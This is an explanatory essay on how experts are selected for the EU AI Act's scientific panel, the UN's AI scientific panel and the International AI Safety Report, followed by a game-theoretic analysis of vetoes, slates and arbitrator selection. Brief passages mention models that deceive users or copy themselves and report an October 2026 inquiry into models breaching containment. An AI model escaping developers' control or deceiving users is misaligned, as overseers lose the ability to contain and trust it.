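The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The panel can also alert the Office to risks. Its advice may lead to action against a company, whereas companies could ignore the expert group's ethics guidelines. The Act therefore requires each panel member to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

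Campaigners wanted the Commission to apply this strictly. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to gain indirect influence over regulators. It wanted the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest, not just manage them, and suggested offering experts who had them a place on the Act's advisory forum instead. It also argued that companies could challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened that March in a case about medicines. If that is right, a member with company ties was a legal risk for the Commission even if the member's advice was sound.

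The Commission's first draft largely met this demand. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes a clause barring experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, and a selection criterion of "absence of conflict of interest". ICCL also asked the Commission to state that any conflict in a candidate's declaration would make the candidate ineligible.

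The final rules moved in the other direction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from being employed by or under contract to a provider during their term, but that clause no longer mentions financial interests. The regulation also drops the draft's criterion on the absence of conflicts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, also noted significant changes on conflicts of interest since the draft.

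When the European Commission advertised the seats in its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), it also required candidates to be free of such jobs and contracts when they applied, not just during their term. They had to declare five years of employment, consultancy and research support, including support for their institution, as well as current investments above a set value. So an academic whose laboratory had taken a company's grant had to disclose it but could still be chosen. The same is probably true of someone with shares in an AI company, whom the draft would have excluded.

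Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, worried about the opposite problem. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) wrote that the best people in the field often have links to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought this acceptable as long as enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group, whereas ICCL wanted every member to be impartial. The Commission ended up closer to ICCL on jobs and contracts and closer to Zenner on grants.

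Zenner objected mainly to national quotas. The Commission needed the member states' approval for the regulation, and he says they used this to demand seats. The EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein were each to have between one and three nationals on the panel, if they had a suitable applicant. Together these countries had to supply at least four-fifths of the members. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus each had someone ready to work on the most advanced models. He would have preferred the Commission to look for specialists anywhere, including people in their 20s and 30s who work on such models, and to avoid "a panel of retirees".

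### The sixty members

The call closed in September 2025 with hundreds of applicants, and the Commission appointed 60 people, the maximum, on 1 June 2026. The members include at least one national of each of the 27 EU countries. Norway and Iceland have one each and Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members come from countries such as the United States, Canada, Britain and China. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, so the quotas left some room for the world-renowned researchers Zenner wanted.

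The nationality rule did not prevent one British research centre from having links to a twelfth of the panel. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that three academics from one of its research centres had joined the panel, along with two former members of the centre. The five are listed as Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel.

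Most members work at universities, and the rest for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research bodies or civil society. The independence rule excludes AI companies' staff but not campaign groups' staff, who only have to declare their jobs. Mantas Mazeika, who counts as Lithuanian, works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that researches and campaigns on the dangers of AI. The center's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed* describes the panel's mandate as "squarely within" the organisation's mission. IARC kept Christopher Portier out of the glyphosate verdict because of a similar job. An AI company could reasonably ask why the Commission treats its staff and a campaigner's staff differently. The Commission could answer that the panel judges companies' products and that a non-profit does not sell any.

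Advocacy groups had no chance to object to individual candidates. IARC posts its likely members before a meeting, but the regulation requires the Commission to publish names only after appointing them. ICCL tried, with some success, to shape the rule that would exclude a whole class of candidates, but the Commission chose the 60 members. If a member leaves, the Commission can take a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants without opening a new call.

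### What the panel cannot know from inside

Companies kept a place on the 174-member advisory forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The forum deals with a broad range of questions about the Act, including technical standards. Company staff and independent experts no longer write advice together, as they did in 2018.

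The loss of expertise is likely to be greatest on questions about what happens inside a laboratory. The call asked for expertise in preventing the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and in models that deceive their users or copy themselves. Employees of the companies building the most advanced models see evidence on these subjects that outsiders do not. Because the ban covers providers of any AI system, it could also exclude a researcher with a contract at a small medical software firm that has no stake in the rules for general-purpose models.

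The panel has some ways to make up for this. The rules bar current ties but not past ones, so a researcher who left an AI company before applying could join, although their knowledge will soon be out of date. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says that the panel includes people with experience in frontier AI and industry. Members can also hold hearings with companies, or ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Such a request needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office decides whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. ICCL had asked for the references to trade secrets to be removed, and for the Office to publish its decisions with reasons.

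In October 2026, the Commission called a special meeting of the panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. An employee of either company on the panel might have given it more information sooner, but would also have been helping to question their own employer. Without company employees, the panel depends on knowing what to ask and on the companies answering fully.

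## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The European Commission could appoint its AI experts itself, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had to submit his candidates for the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote. The panel writes a yearly report on what research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. An advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023 proposed such a panel, and governments agreed to it in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

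### Who would draw up the list

Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 talks on the panel's rules. The early drafts split the choice of members between governments and the Secretary-General, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, both from CADE, a project that follows UN talks on digital policy. From the second revision on, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) had the Secretary-General draw up the whole list of members and the General Assembly approve it.

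| Version (2025) | Who chooses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Advisers serve in a personal capacity |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members; governments and the Secretary-General each fill half the committee | Three-year term |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a "closed list" of 40; the Assembly appoints them | Voluntary disclosure of conflicts of interest |
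| Third revision, June | The Secretary-General recommends 40; the Assembly appoints them | Compulsory disclosure; no UN staff; at most two members of one nationality |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As in the third revision | Compulsory disclosure; no UN staff; at most two members with one affiliation |
| Resolution, 26 August | As in the third revision | Compulsory disclosure; no UN staff; at most two members of one nationality or affiliation |

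Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted governments more involved in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, the wording on nominations kept changing. Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and to "other nominations". The July draft mentioned neither. The UN General Assembly's final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restored "due consideration" for member states' nominations only. Campaign groups and companies thus lost the slight recognition as nominators that the June drafts had given them, though anyone could still apply.

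The nationality limit mainly restricts the United States and China, which have far more AI researchers than most countries. The affiliation limit restricts big employers such as Google. If governments had kept the July text, a dozen Americans from different universities could have joined the panel.

The third revision made disclosure compulsory, but the United Nations also dropped a phrase covering "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A year later, IPEN, the network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, was still pushing for similar words in the chemicals panel's rules. Dropping the phrase probably matters less than it seems to, because the resolution still covers any interest that may affect a member's impartiality.

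Organisations outside government could comment on the rules but not negotiate them. The two lead countries heard from them on 18 February 2025, the day before a session with governments, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and again on 2 April. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for an open nomination process in which every kind of stakeholder could take part. CCIA (2025), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, wanted the panel to have as much flexibility as possible. On the campaigners' side, Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, which organisations and individuals signed after the April consultation, welcomed the attention to geographic and gender balance in nominations. The resolution includes an open call and requires balance, so both sides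 got something they supported, but it gives neither a way to object to a candidate.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested bringing politics in at a later stage, with an expert committee drafting the annual report and an advisory council reviewing it, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Governments did not adopt this proposal, and the resolution gives them no power to approve the text, so choosing the members became their main chance to influence what the panel would write.

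### From 2,600 applicants to 40

Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025), applicants submitted a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English, for an unpaid three-year post. They could come from any part of AI research or from fields such as law, ethics and economics. Companies and campaign groups could encourage their staff to apply, but unpaid work favours professors and the staff of large firms, whose employers are more likely to spare them the time, over people from small organisations.

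According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. Guterres therefore had even more room to balance region and sex than the IPCC's bureaus had.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the applications. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called their review independent. UN staff could not apply, so the reviewers had no colleagues among the candidates, but all three bodies had an interest in the panel because they help to staff its secretariat. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help because UN agencies compete for mandates and money in this field. The three bodies had more influence than that before the panel existed, because they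 screened the candidates.

On 4 February 2026 Guterres announced 40 names from 37 countries, listed by IISD, a research institute. His letter to the Assembly's president, quoted in MEXC's *Maria Ressa among 40 experts recommended to join UN’s scientific panel* (2026), repeated the resolution's criteria and gave the number of applicants as about 2,700. Neither the quoted text of the letter nor the FAQ includes a shortlist, the reviewers' assessments or the names of the candidates governments had nominated.

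The Assembly voted eight days after Guterres announced his experts, which left a company or campaign group that objected to one of them little time to find a government willing to raise the objection. IARC, by comparison, posts its likely members about two months before a meeting.

### Who the forty are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a short biography of each member. The breakdown below uses the UN's regional groups, the blocs through which governments share out seats.

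| Regional group | Members | Women | Main job at a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including North America, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Africa | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 7 |

Guterres chose nearly equal numbers of men and women, and every region has members. Africa has a fifth of the seats but more than a quarter of the UN's member states. The West has the largest share of seats by a clear margin, although its lead is smaller than in AI research.

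The regional count is based on nationality, but many members work outside their home countries. According to the biographies, eight members work at American universities, but only two of them, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, count as Americans. The others come from Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Of the eight African members, four have posts at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and two at universities in Africa. The panel therefore has fewer people working in poor countries than the nationality figures suggest. Members who work abroad may still know their home countries well, as a Senegalese professor at Princeton may know Senegal, and one of the four, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. The affiliation limit mattered at Princeton and ETH Zurich, which have two members each.

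Thirty of the panel's 40 members work mainly for universities or research institutes. Seven work for companies, one each at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS, which one of the African members runs. Of the other three, Maria Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, Bilal Mateen is chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, and no employer is listed in the biography of the Mexican member, Carlos Coello Coello. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, or mainly for a campaign group.

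Some panel members have ties to both research institutions and companies. Silvio Savarese is Salesforce's chief scientist and also a professor at Stanford. Among the members counted as academics or institute staff, Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese laboratory, Vukosi Marivate co-founded the company Lelapa AI, and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions. Oweke correctly counts four members with primary jobs at big American technology firms, but this count leaves out founders and members with part-time company ties.

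The members vary least in discipline. About four in five are computer scientists or others who work mainly on AI. The rest include two physicists, a philosopher, a journalist, an economist, a physician and a specialist in children's rights online. Guterres had asked for candidates from law, public policy and economics, so either few strong candidates from those fields applied or the reviewers preferred technical expertise.

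### One vote on forty names

The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The list passed by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 member states did not vote.

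The United States objected to the panel itself, which its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, she also warned that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies on AI and complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Neither account reports that she objected to a particular member. Her complaint about transparency had some basis, since the UN revealed little about the screening, but it would have been more persuasive from a government that wanted the panel to exist.

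Ukraine supported the panel and joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the member Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. According to his own biography, Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, which is state-owned, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

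Mexico praised the list's balance of regions, disciplines and levels of technological development, and very much regretted that anyone had requested a vote on "the list as a whole". Uruguay, speaking for the bloc of developing countries, also regretted the vote. Earlier in the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed two people, one of them American, to the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body, and nobody had asked for a vote. Mexico and Uruguay would presumably have preferred the Assembly to appoint the panel the same way.

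Voting on the list as a whole prevented governments from removing individual members. If the Assembly had considered the names one at a time, Ukraine could have asked for a vote on Neznamov, and Russia would have had good reason to challenge someone else in response. The United States might have challenged the two Chinese members, or China the two Americans. Each removal would also have upset the panel's balance. Without Neznamov, for instance, eastern Europe would have had two members, and a replacement from the region would have had to fit the limits on nationality and affiliation. In Geneva that same month, a dispute over one nominee left a region's bureau seats on the chemicals panel empty.

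The single vote on all 40 members also hid how much support each one had. The tally records Ukraine's abstention the same way as Tunisia's, though the UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Tunisia's. Some of the 117 governments that voted in favour may have shared Ukraine's doubts about Neznamov, but they could not oppose him without also opposing the other 39 people.

Ukraine's argument that an employer may compromise a member would apply equally to the four members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke recalls that governments had broadly agreed during the negotiations to protect the panel from big technology firms. No government raises these four members in the UN's account of the meeting. Because there was a single vote on the whole panel, a delegation uneasy about them had to either accept everyone or join the United States in opposing the panel.

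Campaign groups and companies had no vote and could reach the Assembly only through a government. The easiest thing to request from a friendly delegation was a statement like Ukraine's, which recorded an objection without endangering the panel.

### The co-chairs and the first report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, online, and its members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments could not vote on the co-chairs, unlike on the climate panel, where they voted Robert Watson out as chair in 2002.

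Both co-chairs had taken public positions on AI or on the technology industry. Bengio co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, campaigns for press freedom and what she calls information integrity. The American Chemistry Council thought this kind of record disqualified Deborah Rice from chairing a panel on flame retardants. An AI company with the same complaint would have had no official to appeal to, because only the panel's other 38 members could have chosen different co-chairs.

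The resolution sets out almost no rules for how the panel works. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on anything more detailed, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules on drafting, decisions and conflicts of interest. On the climate and biodiversity panels, governments decide such rules in plenary. In February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to make the procedures public.

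The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva the following week. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The UN says it neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. The next report is due in May 2027.

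In a criticism published a week later, Tucker and colleagues asked why the report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more room than the harms that existing systems already cause, and observed that this matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they objected that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so a reader could not tell whether the ranking followed from the evidence or from the panel's membership. The critics were not hostile to the panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that proposed it. The match is weak evidence that the members' interests influenced the report, since experts on catastrophic risk may have been prominent on the panel because Guterres and the reviewers already thought the subject important.

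Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the report relied on evidence from AI developers, such as benchmark scores, while warning that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Removing panel members who work for these developers would not solve this problem, because the panel would still need the developers' data.

They also objected that the panel had mostly smoothed over its disagreements, noting only that "no member endorses every point". A member who disagreed strongly therefore had no visible place to say so, unlike Kudla on the German nuclear waste commission, who could publish an objection to a single number.

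### Interests that the public cannot see

A single paragraph of the resolution sets the panel's rule on conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal conflict when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so throughout their term. The paragraph does not specify who reads the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or when a member has to stay out of a discussion. When the panel first met, Guterres spoke of scientific independence "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The safeguards available to cite then were that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts, and the UN's FAQ lists the same two.

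Other bodies do more with disclosures. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before its meetings and reports. The climate panel's committee reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish every member's declaration and set up a committee that can require members to step aside. The independence rule in the EU's AI Act is stricter and would keep the employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce off the European panel.

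The case for keeping the four members on the UN panel is that it gains their inside knowledge and that four people out of 40 cannot dictate a report. Those arguments would be easier to accept if readers knew what each member had declared. A public list would also protect the members by showing which ties the UN knew about and had accepted.

The rule also covers donors only briefly. The resolution lets companies, banks and foundations give money to the panel if the contributions are public, so a company that failed to get anyone onto the panel could still help pay for it. The panel named its donors in the July report, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions. They would prefer pooled funds that no donor can connect to a particular piece of work. Unlike the biodiversity panel's rules, the resolution does not require governments to approve large contributions to a single activity.

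The dispute reached the press on 25 September 2026 with Ahmed's investigation. According to its headline, the donors had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest as a result. That acknowledgement could mean anything from confirming that a donor had a financial interest to conceding that a member should have stayed out of part of the report. The panel would have looked better if it had disclosed the information on its own website before a newspaper did.

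AI companies also gained seats on a new UN body in the summer. The ITU, which had helped to screen the panel's candidates, convened an AI for Good Global Commission, due to meet for the first time on 8 July 2026. Its co-chairs were to be Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic among the other members. The names announced at that point included no campaigners. Salesforce and Microsoft now have someone on both bodies. Executives can argue openly for their firms on the commission, which weakens the case for seating company staff on the scientific panel as well.

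### A panel whose members governments name

The International AI Safety Report is a separate assessment that Britain announced at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, according to the UK government. Governments name their own members of its Expert Advisory Panel rather than voting on a list. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice from July 2025, says the panel consists of nominees from the 30 countries invited to the summit and from the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Canada named its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, while Brazil and Chile named academics. Australia had not yet named anyone.

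The arrangement avoids disputes like the one over Neznamov, because no government has to approve another's choice. But if most governments send computer scientists, or most send men, Britain cannot easily correct the imbalance, and a government that is slow to nominate leaves its seat empty. Britain had also made the most important decision about membership when it chose which 30 countries to invite, leaving out more than 160 UN members. A company or campaign group that wants a say has to persuade its own government to nominate someone sympathetic, and countries outside the summit cannot nominate anyone.

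The nominees also have a smaller job than the UN panel's 40 members. They advise the chair on the report's content and promote its findings in their own countries, whereas the UN members are jointly responsible for their report. Governments that name advisers directly can more easily accept a chair they did not choose.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. Britain commissioned him for the first, he joined the second through an open application and its members elected him co-chair, and the European Commission appointed him to the third. Convenors evidently regard him as acceptable to both scientists and governments, as others once regarded Sridath Ramphal, who sat on five global commissions. The overlap lets the panels share what they learn, but it also means that similar warnings from all three are not independent judgements, and a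 company that distrusts Bengio has a reason to discount them all.

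## How vetoes, added deciders and slates change who is chosen

The UN's AI panel might have looked very different if governments had been able to strike names from the list of 40. A small example shows how much depends on the selection rule. Twelve people are candidates for a panel of six. Industry favours four of them, campaigners favour another four, and the other four are neutral, meaning neither camp objects to them.

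### Vetoing people and accepting lists

If each camp may veto as many candidates as it likes, industry strikes the campaigners' four and the campaigners strike industry's four, leaving only four neutrals for six seats. If the campaigners suspect that two of the neutrals lean towards industry, they strike those as well, and the panel is down to two people. This can happen even when both camps are reasonable, because a camp loses nothing by using a veto and can always hope for someone better.

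Now suppose the convenor proposes a slate with two people from each set of four. Each camp must accept the whole slate or have no panel. Let each camp score a panel by counting its own favourites and subtracting the other camp's, and let it score having no panel at −1. The slate scores 0 for both camps, so both accept it. Of the 924 ways to choose six people from the twelve, both camps would accept 632, those on which neither camp's favourites outnumber the other's by more than one. With unlimited individual vetoes, no panel of six is possible.

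### Limited strikes

A convenor can keep individual vetoes and still fill the panel by limiting how many each group can use. If there are m candidates and each of n groups can strike s of them, at least m − ns candidates remain. Exactly that many remain when every group uses all its strikes and no two groups strike the same person. With twelve candidates and three groups that can strike two each, at least six remain, just enough to fill the panel. If the third group is an academy of scientists that strikes two of the neutrals, two people from each set remain, the same as under the slate.

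If there are only two camps, each can have three strikes. Industry then removes three of the campaigners' people, the campaigners remove three of industry's, and the panel has four neutrals and one person from each camp.

*Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise* (Barberà and Coelho, 2024) describes how JAMS, a large American arbitration service, chooses arbitrators. When a case needs three, JAMS sends the two parties at least ten names. Each party may strike up to three and ranks the rest, and JAMS appoints the three with the best combined ranking. With ten names, at least four remain after the strikes, one more than JAMS needs.

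The formula guarantees enough members but does not determine who they are. If the convenor had listed eight industry favourites, two campaigners' favourites and two neutrals, three strikes by each side could leave five industry favourites and one neutral. Limited strikes therefore protect each side from a lopsided list much less than unlimited strikes do, and they give more power to whoever writes the first list.

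### More deciders and more seats

In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) explains that adding a veto player can shrink or even empty the set of changes that everyone accepts. Adding one can also leave the set unchanged, if the newcomer's wishes lie between those of the existing players, but it can never enlarge the set.

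If the convenor in the example also needs the academy's approval, and the academy insists on at least three neutrals, the number of acceptable panels falls from 632 to 208. If the academy insisted on five, no panel would be acceptable, because there are only four neutrals. But adding a ministry that objected only when one camp outnumbered the other by more than two would make no difference, because the camps would already have rejected every such panel.

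Spain's parliament needs a two-thirds majority to renew several judicial bodies, and Barberà and Coelho report that the process stalled for years because the main parties could not agree. Lowering the threshold can help. Tsebelis cites the European Union, where in practice every government had been able to block a law in the Council of Ministers. Once governments began using qualified-majority voting under the Single European Act, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. A convenor could likewise ask for the consent of most groups instead of all of them, though the group it overrides may be the one that can do the most damage from outside.

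Adding seats can have the opposite effect to adding deciders, making agreement easier. Sebenius, in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argues from international cases that adding issues to a negotiation can create room for an agreement, and extra seats may work similarly. Suppose each camp insists on three of its own people and the academy insists on two neutrals. No panel of six can meet all these demands, but 96 different panels of eight can.

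Enlarging the panel helps the camps agree only if they care about having particular people on it. If each camp wants half the votes, a larger panel brings them no closer to agreement. A camp may also unexpectedly lose its power to block decisions, since three members can block a majority vote on a panel of six but not on a panel of eight. Under consensus, this difference hardly matters.

The convenors of the dams commission added both deciders and seats. The extra deciders probably ruled out few previously feasible membership lists, because the campaigners could already hold up the process by threatening to leave.

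### When a threat to leave is credible

A group's threat to leave a panel is credible only if the group would be better off outside it. Economists have studied the same question in bargaining over money. Suppose two people would normally split $100 evenly. If one of them could get only $30 elsewhere, the other can ignore her threat to leave, because she would be giving up $50 for $30. If she could get $60 elsewhere, he would have to offer her at least that. The conventional method of prediction gives a different result in the $30 case. It treats the $30 as her starting point and splits the remaining $70, which gives her $65. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the prediction that an alternative affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually take it, and this prediction did well against the conventional method.

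Campaigners who rate staying outside the panel at −1 are bluffing if they threaten to leave over a balanced slate, which they rate at 0, but not if the slate is four industry people and two neutrals, which they rate at −4. To keep them, the convenor only has to raise that slate's score to −1, so the threat will not necessarily get them a balanced panel.

Even a sincere threat achieves nothing if the convenor would rather go ahead without the campaigners than change the list.

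A company whose product stays on sale while nobody assesses it might rate having no panel at +1. It would then reject a balanced slate and accept only panels on which industry outnumbered the campaigners. The campaigners, who still rate having no panel at −1, would accept being outnumbered by one. The company gets a better panel because delay does not hurt it.

### The power of whoever writes the slate

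A convenor who writes the slate can exploit the camps' fear of having no panel. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains how this works for local budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters must either approve it or accept a fallback level fixed by law. The official can spend more than most voters want if a majority prefers the proposal to the fallback. The worse the fallback is for voters, the more the official can spend. Voters may therefore be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval, because rejecting the proposal would no longer leave them with no service at all.

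Suppose the convenor of the six-member panel quietly sides with the campaigners. If industry rates having no panel at −1, it would accept a proposal of three campaigners' allies, two industry allies and one neutral member. At −2, it would accept four campaigners' allies and two of its own. At −4, it would accept four campaigners' allies and two neutral members. In each case the convenor threatens no one and can truthfully say that both camps agreed to the list.

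Evidence from Oregon suggests that a better fallback weakens the proposer's power. School districts there held votes on their budgets, and before 1987 the fallback if voters rejected a budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

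The convenor of a panel could offer a similar safety net by announcing a default panel in advance, such as the four neutrals and one person from each camp, which would serve if the camps rejected the slate. Both camps would score the default at 0, so neither would accept a slate that left it outnumbered, and the convenor could get only balanced panels approved. A company could also no longer gain by blocking the slate, since a panel would meet anyway. But someone would have to choose the default, and the camps would then fight over that choice.

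### An experiment on choosing arbitrators

The example so far assumes that the camps are honest about whom they dislike. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) studies what happens when they are not. It examines veto-rank, a common procedure in which two parties receive the same list, and each strikes just under half the names and ranks the rest without seeing the other's choices. The remaining candidate with the best combined rank wins, and a lottery settles ties. If both parties are honest, each finds the winner at least as good as the middle name in its own ranking, and there is no other candidate both would have preferred.

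A party can sometimes do better by being dishonest, however. Suppose there are five candidates, *a* to *e*. One party prefers them in alphabetical order, and the other agrees except that it puts *b* ahead of *a*. If both are honest, each strikes *d* and *e*, and a lottery decides between *a* and *b*. The first party can do better by striking *b* instead of *d*, which makes *a* the winner. But if the second party also strikes its rival's favourite, *a*, then *c* wins, though it is only the third choice of both. De Clippel and colleagues prove that no procedure in which the two parties move at the same time can rule out such results.

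Under a proposed procedure called shortlisting, one party picks three of the five names and the other chooses the winner from those three. The first party does best by picking its own favourite among the other's top three, plus the two names the other likes least. The second party then has no reason to choose anyone else, and the result passes both tests.

In an experiment comparing the procedures, 158 students at New York University played for money over 40 rounds, with five options worth between nothing and a dollar. Seventy students used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting. A result counts as bad in the table below if both players would have preferred another option, or if it was worse than one player's middle choice.

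| How the two players' preferences compared | Honest play under veto-rank | Bad results, veto-rank | Bad results, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two options | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over first and third choice, same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, one player's favourite the other's last choice | 26% | 21% | 10% |

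Shortlisting did better in every case, although the difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. The gain in money was small. In the second case, for instance, the two players together averaged $1.72 a round under shortlisting and $1.67 under veto-rank. Practice did not fix the problem with veto-rank. In the three cases where the players' interests partly coincided, those who played the case later in the session got bad results slightly more often.

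The third case suggests that people who write lists risk retaliation if they leave out a compromise. Both players ranked the same option second, so the first player could have offered it. Many instead offered their own favourite and two options that were nearly worthless to both players. Some second players then picked one of the nearly worthless options, which cost them money but punished the first player more. Second players rarely did this in the second case, where there was no compromise to leave out. In the third case, 42 percent of first players included the compromise, perhaps because they expected to be punished otherwise.

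If a convenor exploits a camp's fear of having no panel as far as possible, the camp may therefore refuse even when the scores predict that it will accept. Campaigners and companies answer to members and shareholders, and may be angrier or more calculating than students playing for a dollar.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, in De Clippel and colleagues' study of public-sector arbitration in New Jersey from 1985 to 1996, where unions and employers used veto-rank. In 249 instances, an employer had the same two arbitrators on its list in two cases and nobody had hired either arbitrator in between. The employer reversed its ranking of the two in about a third of these instances. De Clippel and colleagues take this as a sign of strategy, but an employer might also want an economist for a dispute over pay and a lawyer for one over dismissals.

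### The rule of k names

Shortlisting belongs to a wider family of procedures. Under the rule of k names, a committee votes for a list of k candidates and one person from outside the committee appoints one of them. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2010) reports that institutions have used versions of this rule since the distant past, and shows that the length of the list determines how power is divided between the committee and the chooser. The chooser has no choice if the list contains only one name, and the committee has no influence if it contains every candidate.

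Their 2024 paper extends the rule to whole panels. One party lists k candidates, and the other picks all the members from that list. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice already does something similar when it has several vacancies, giving the president a list with two more names than there are seats. If both parties know each other's preferences, the result is the first party's favourite panel drawn from the second party's top c − k + v candidates, where c is the number of candidates and v the number of seats.

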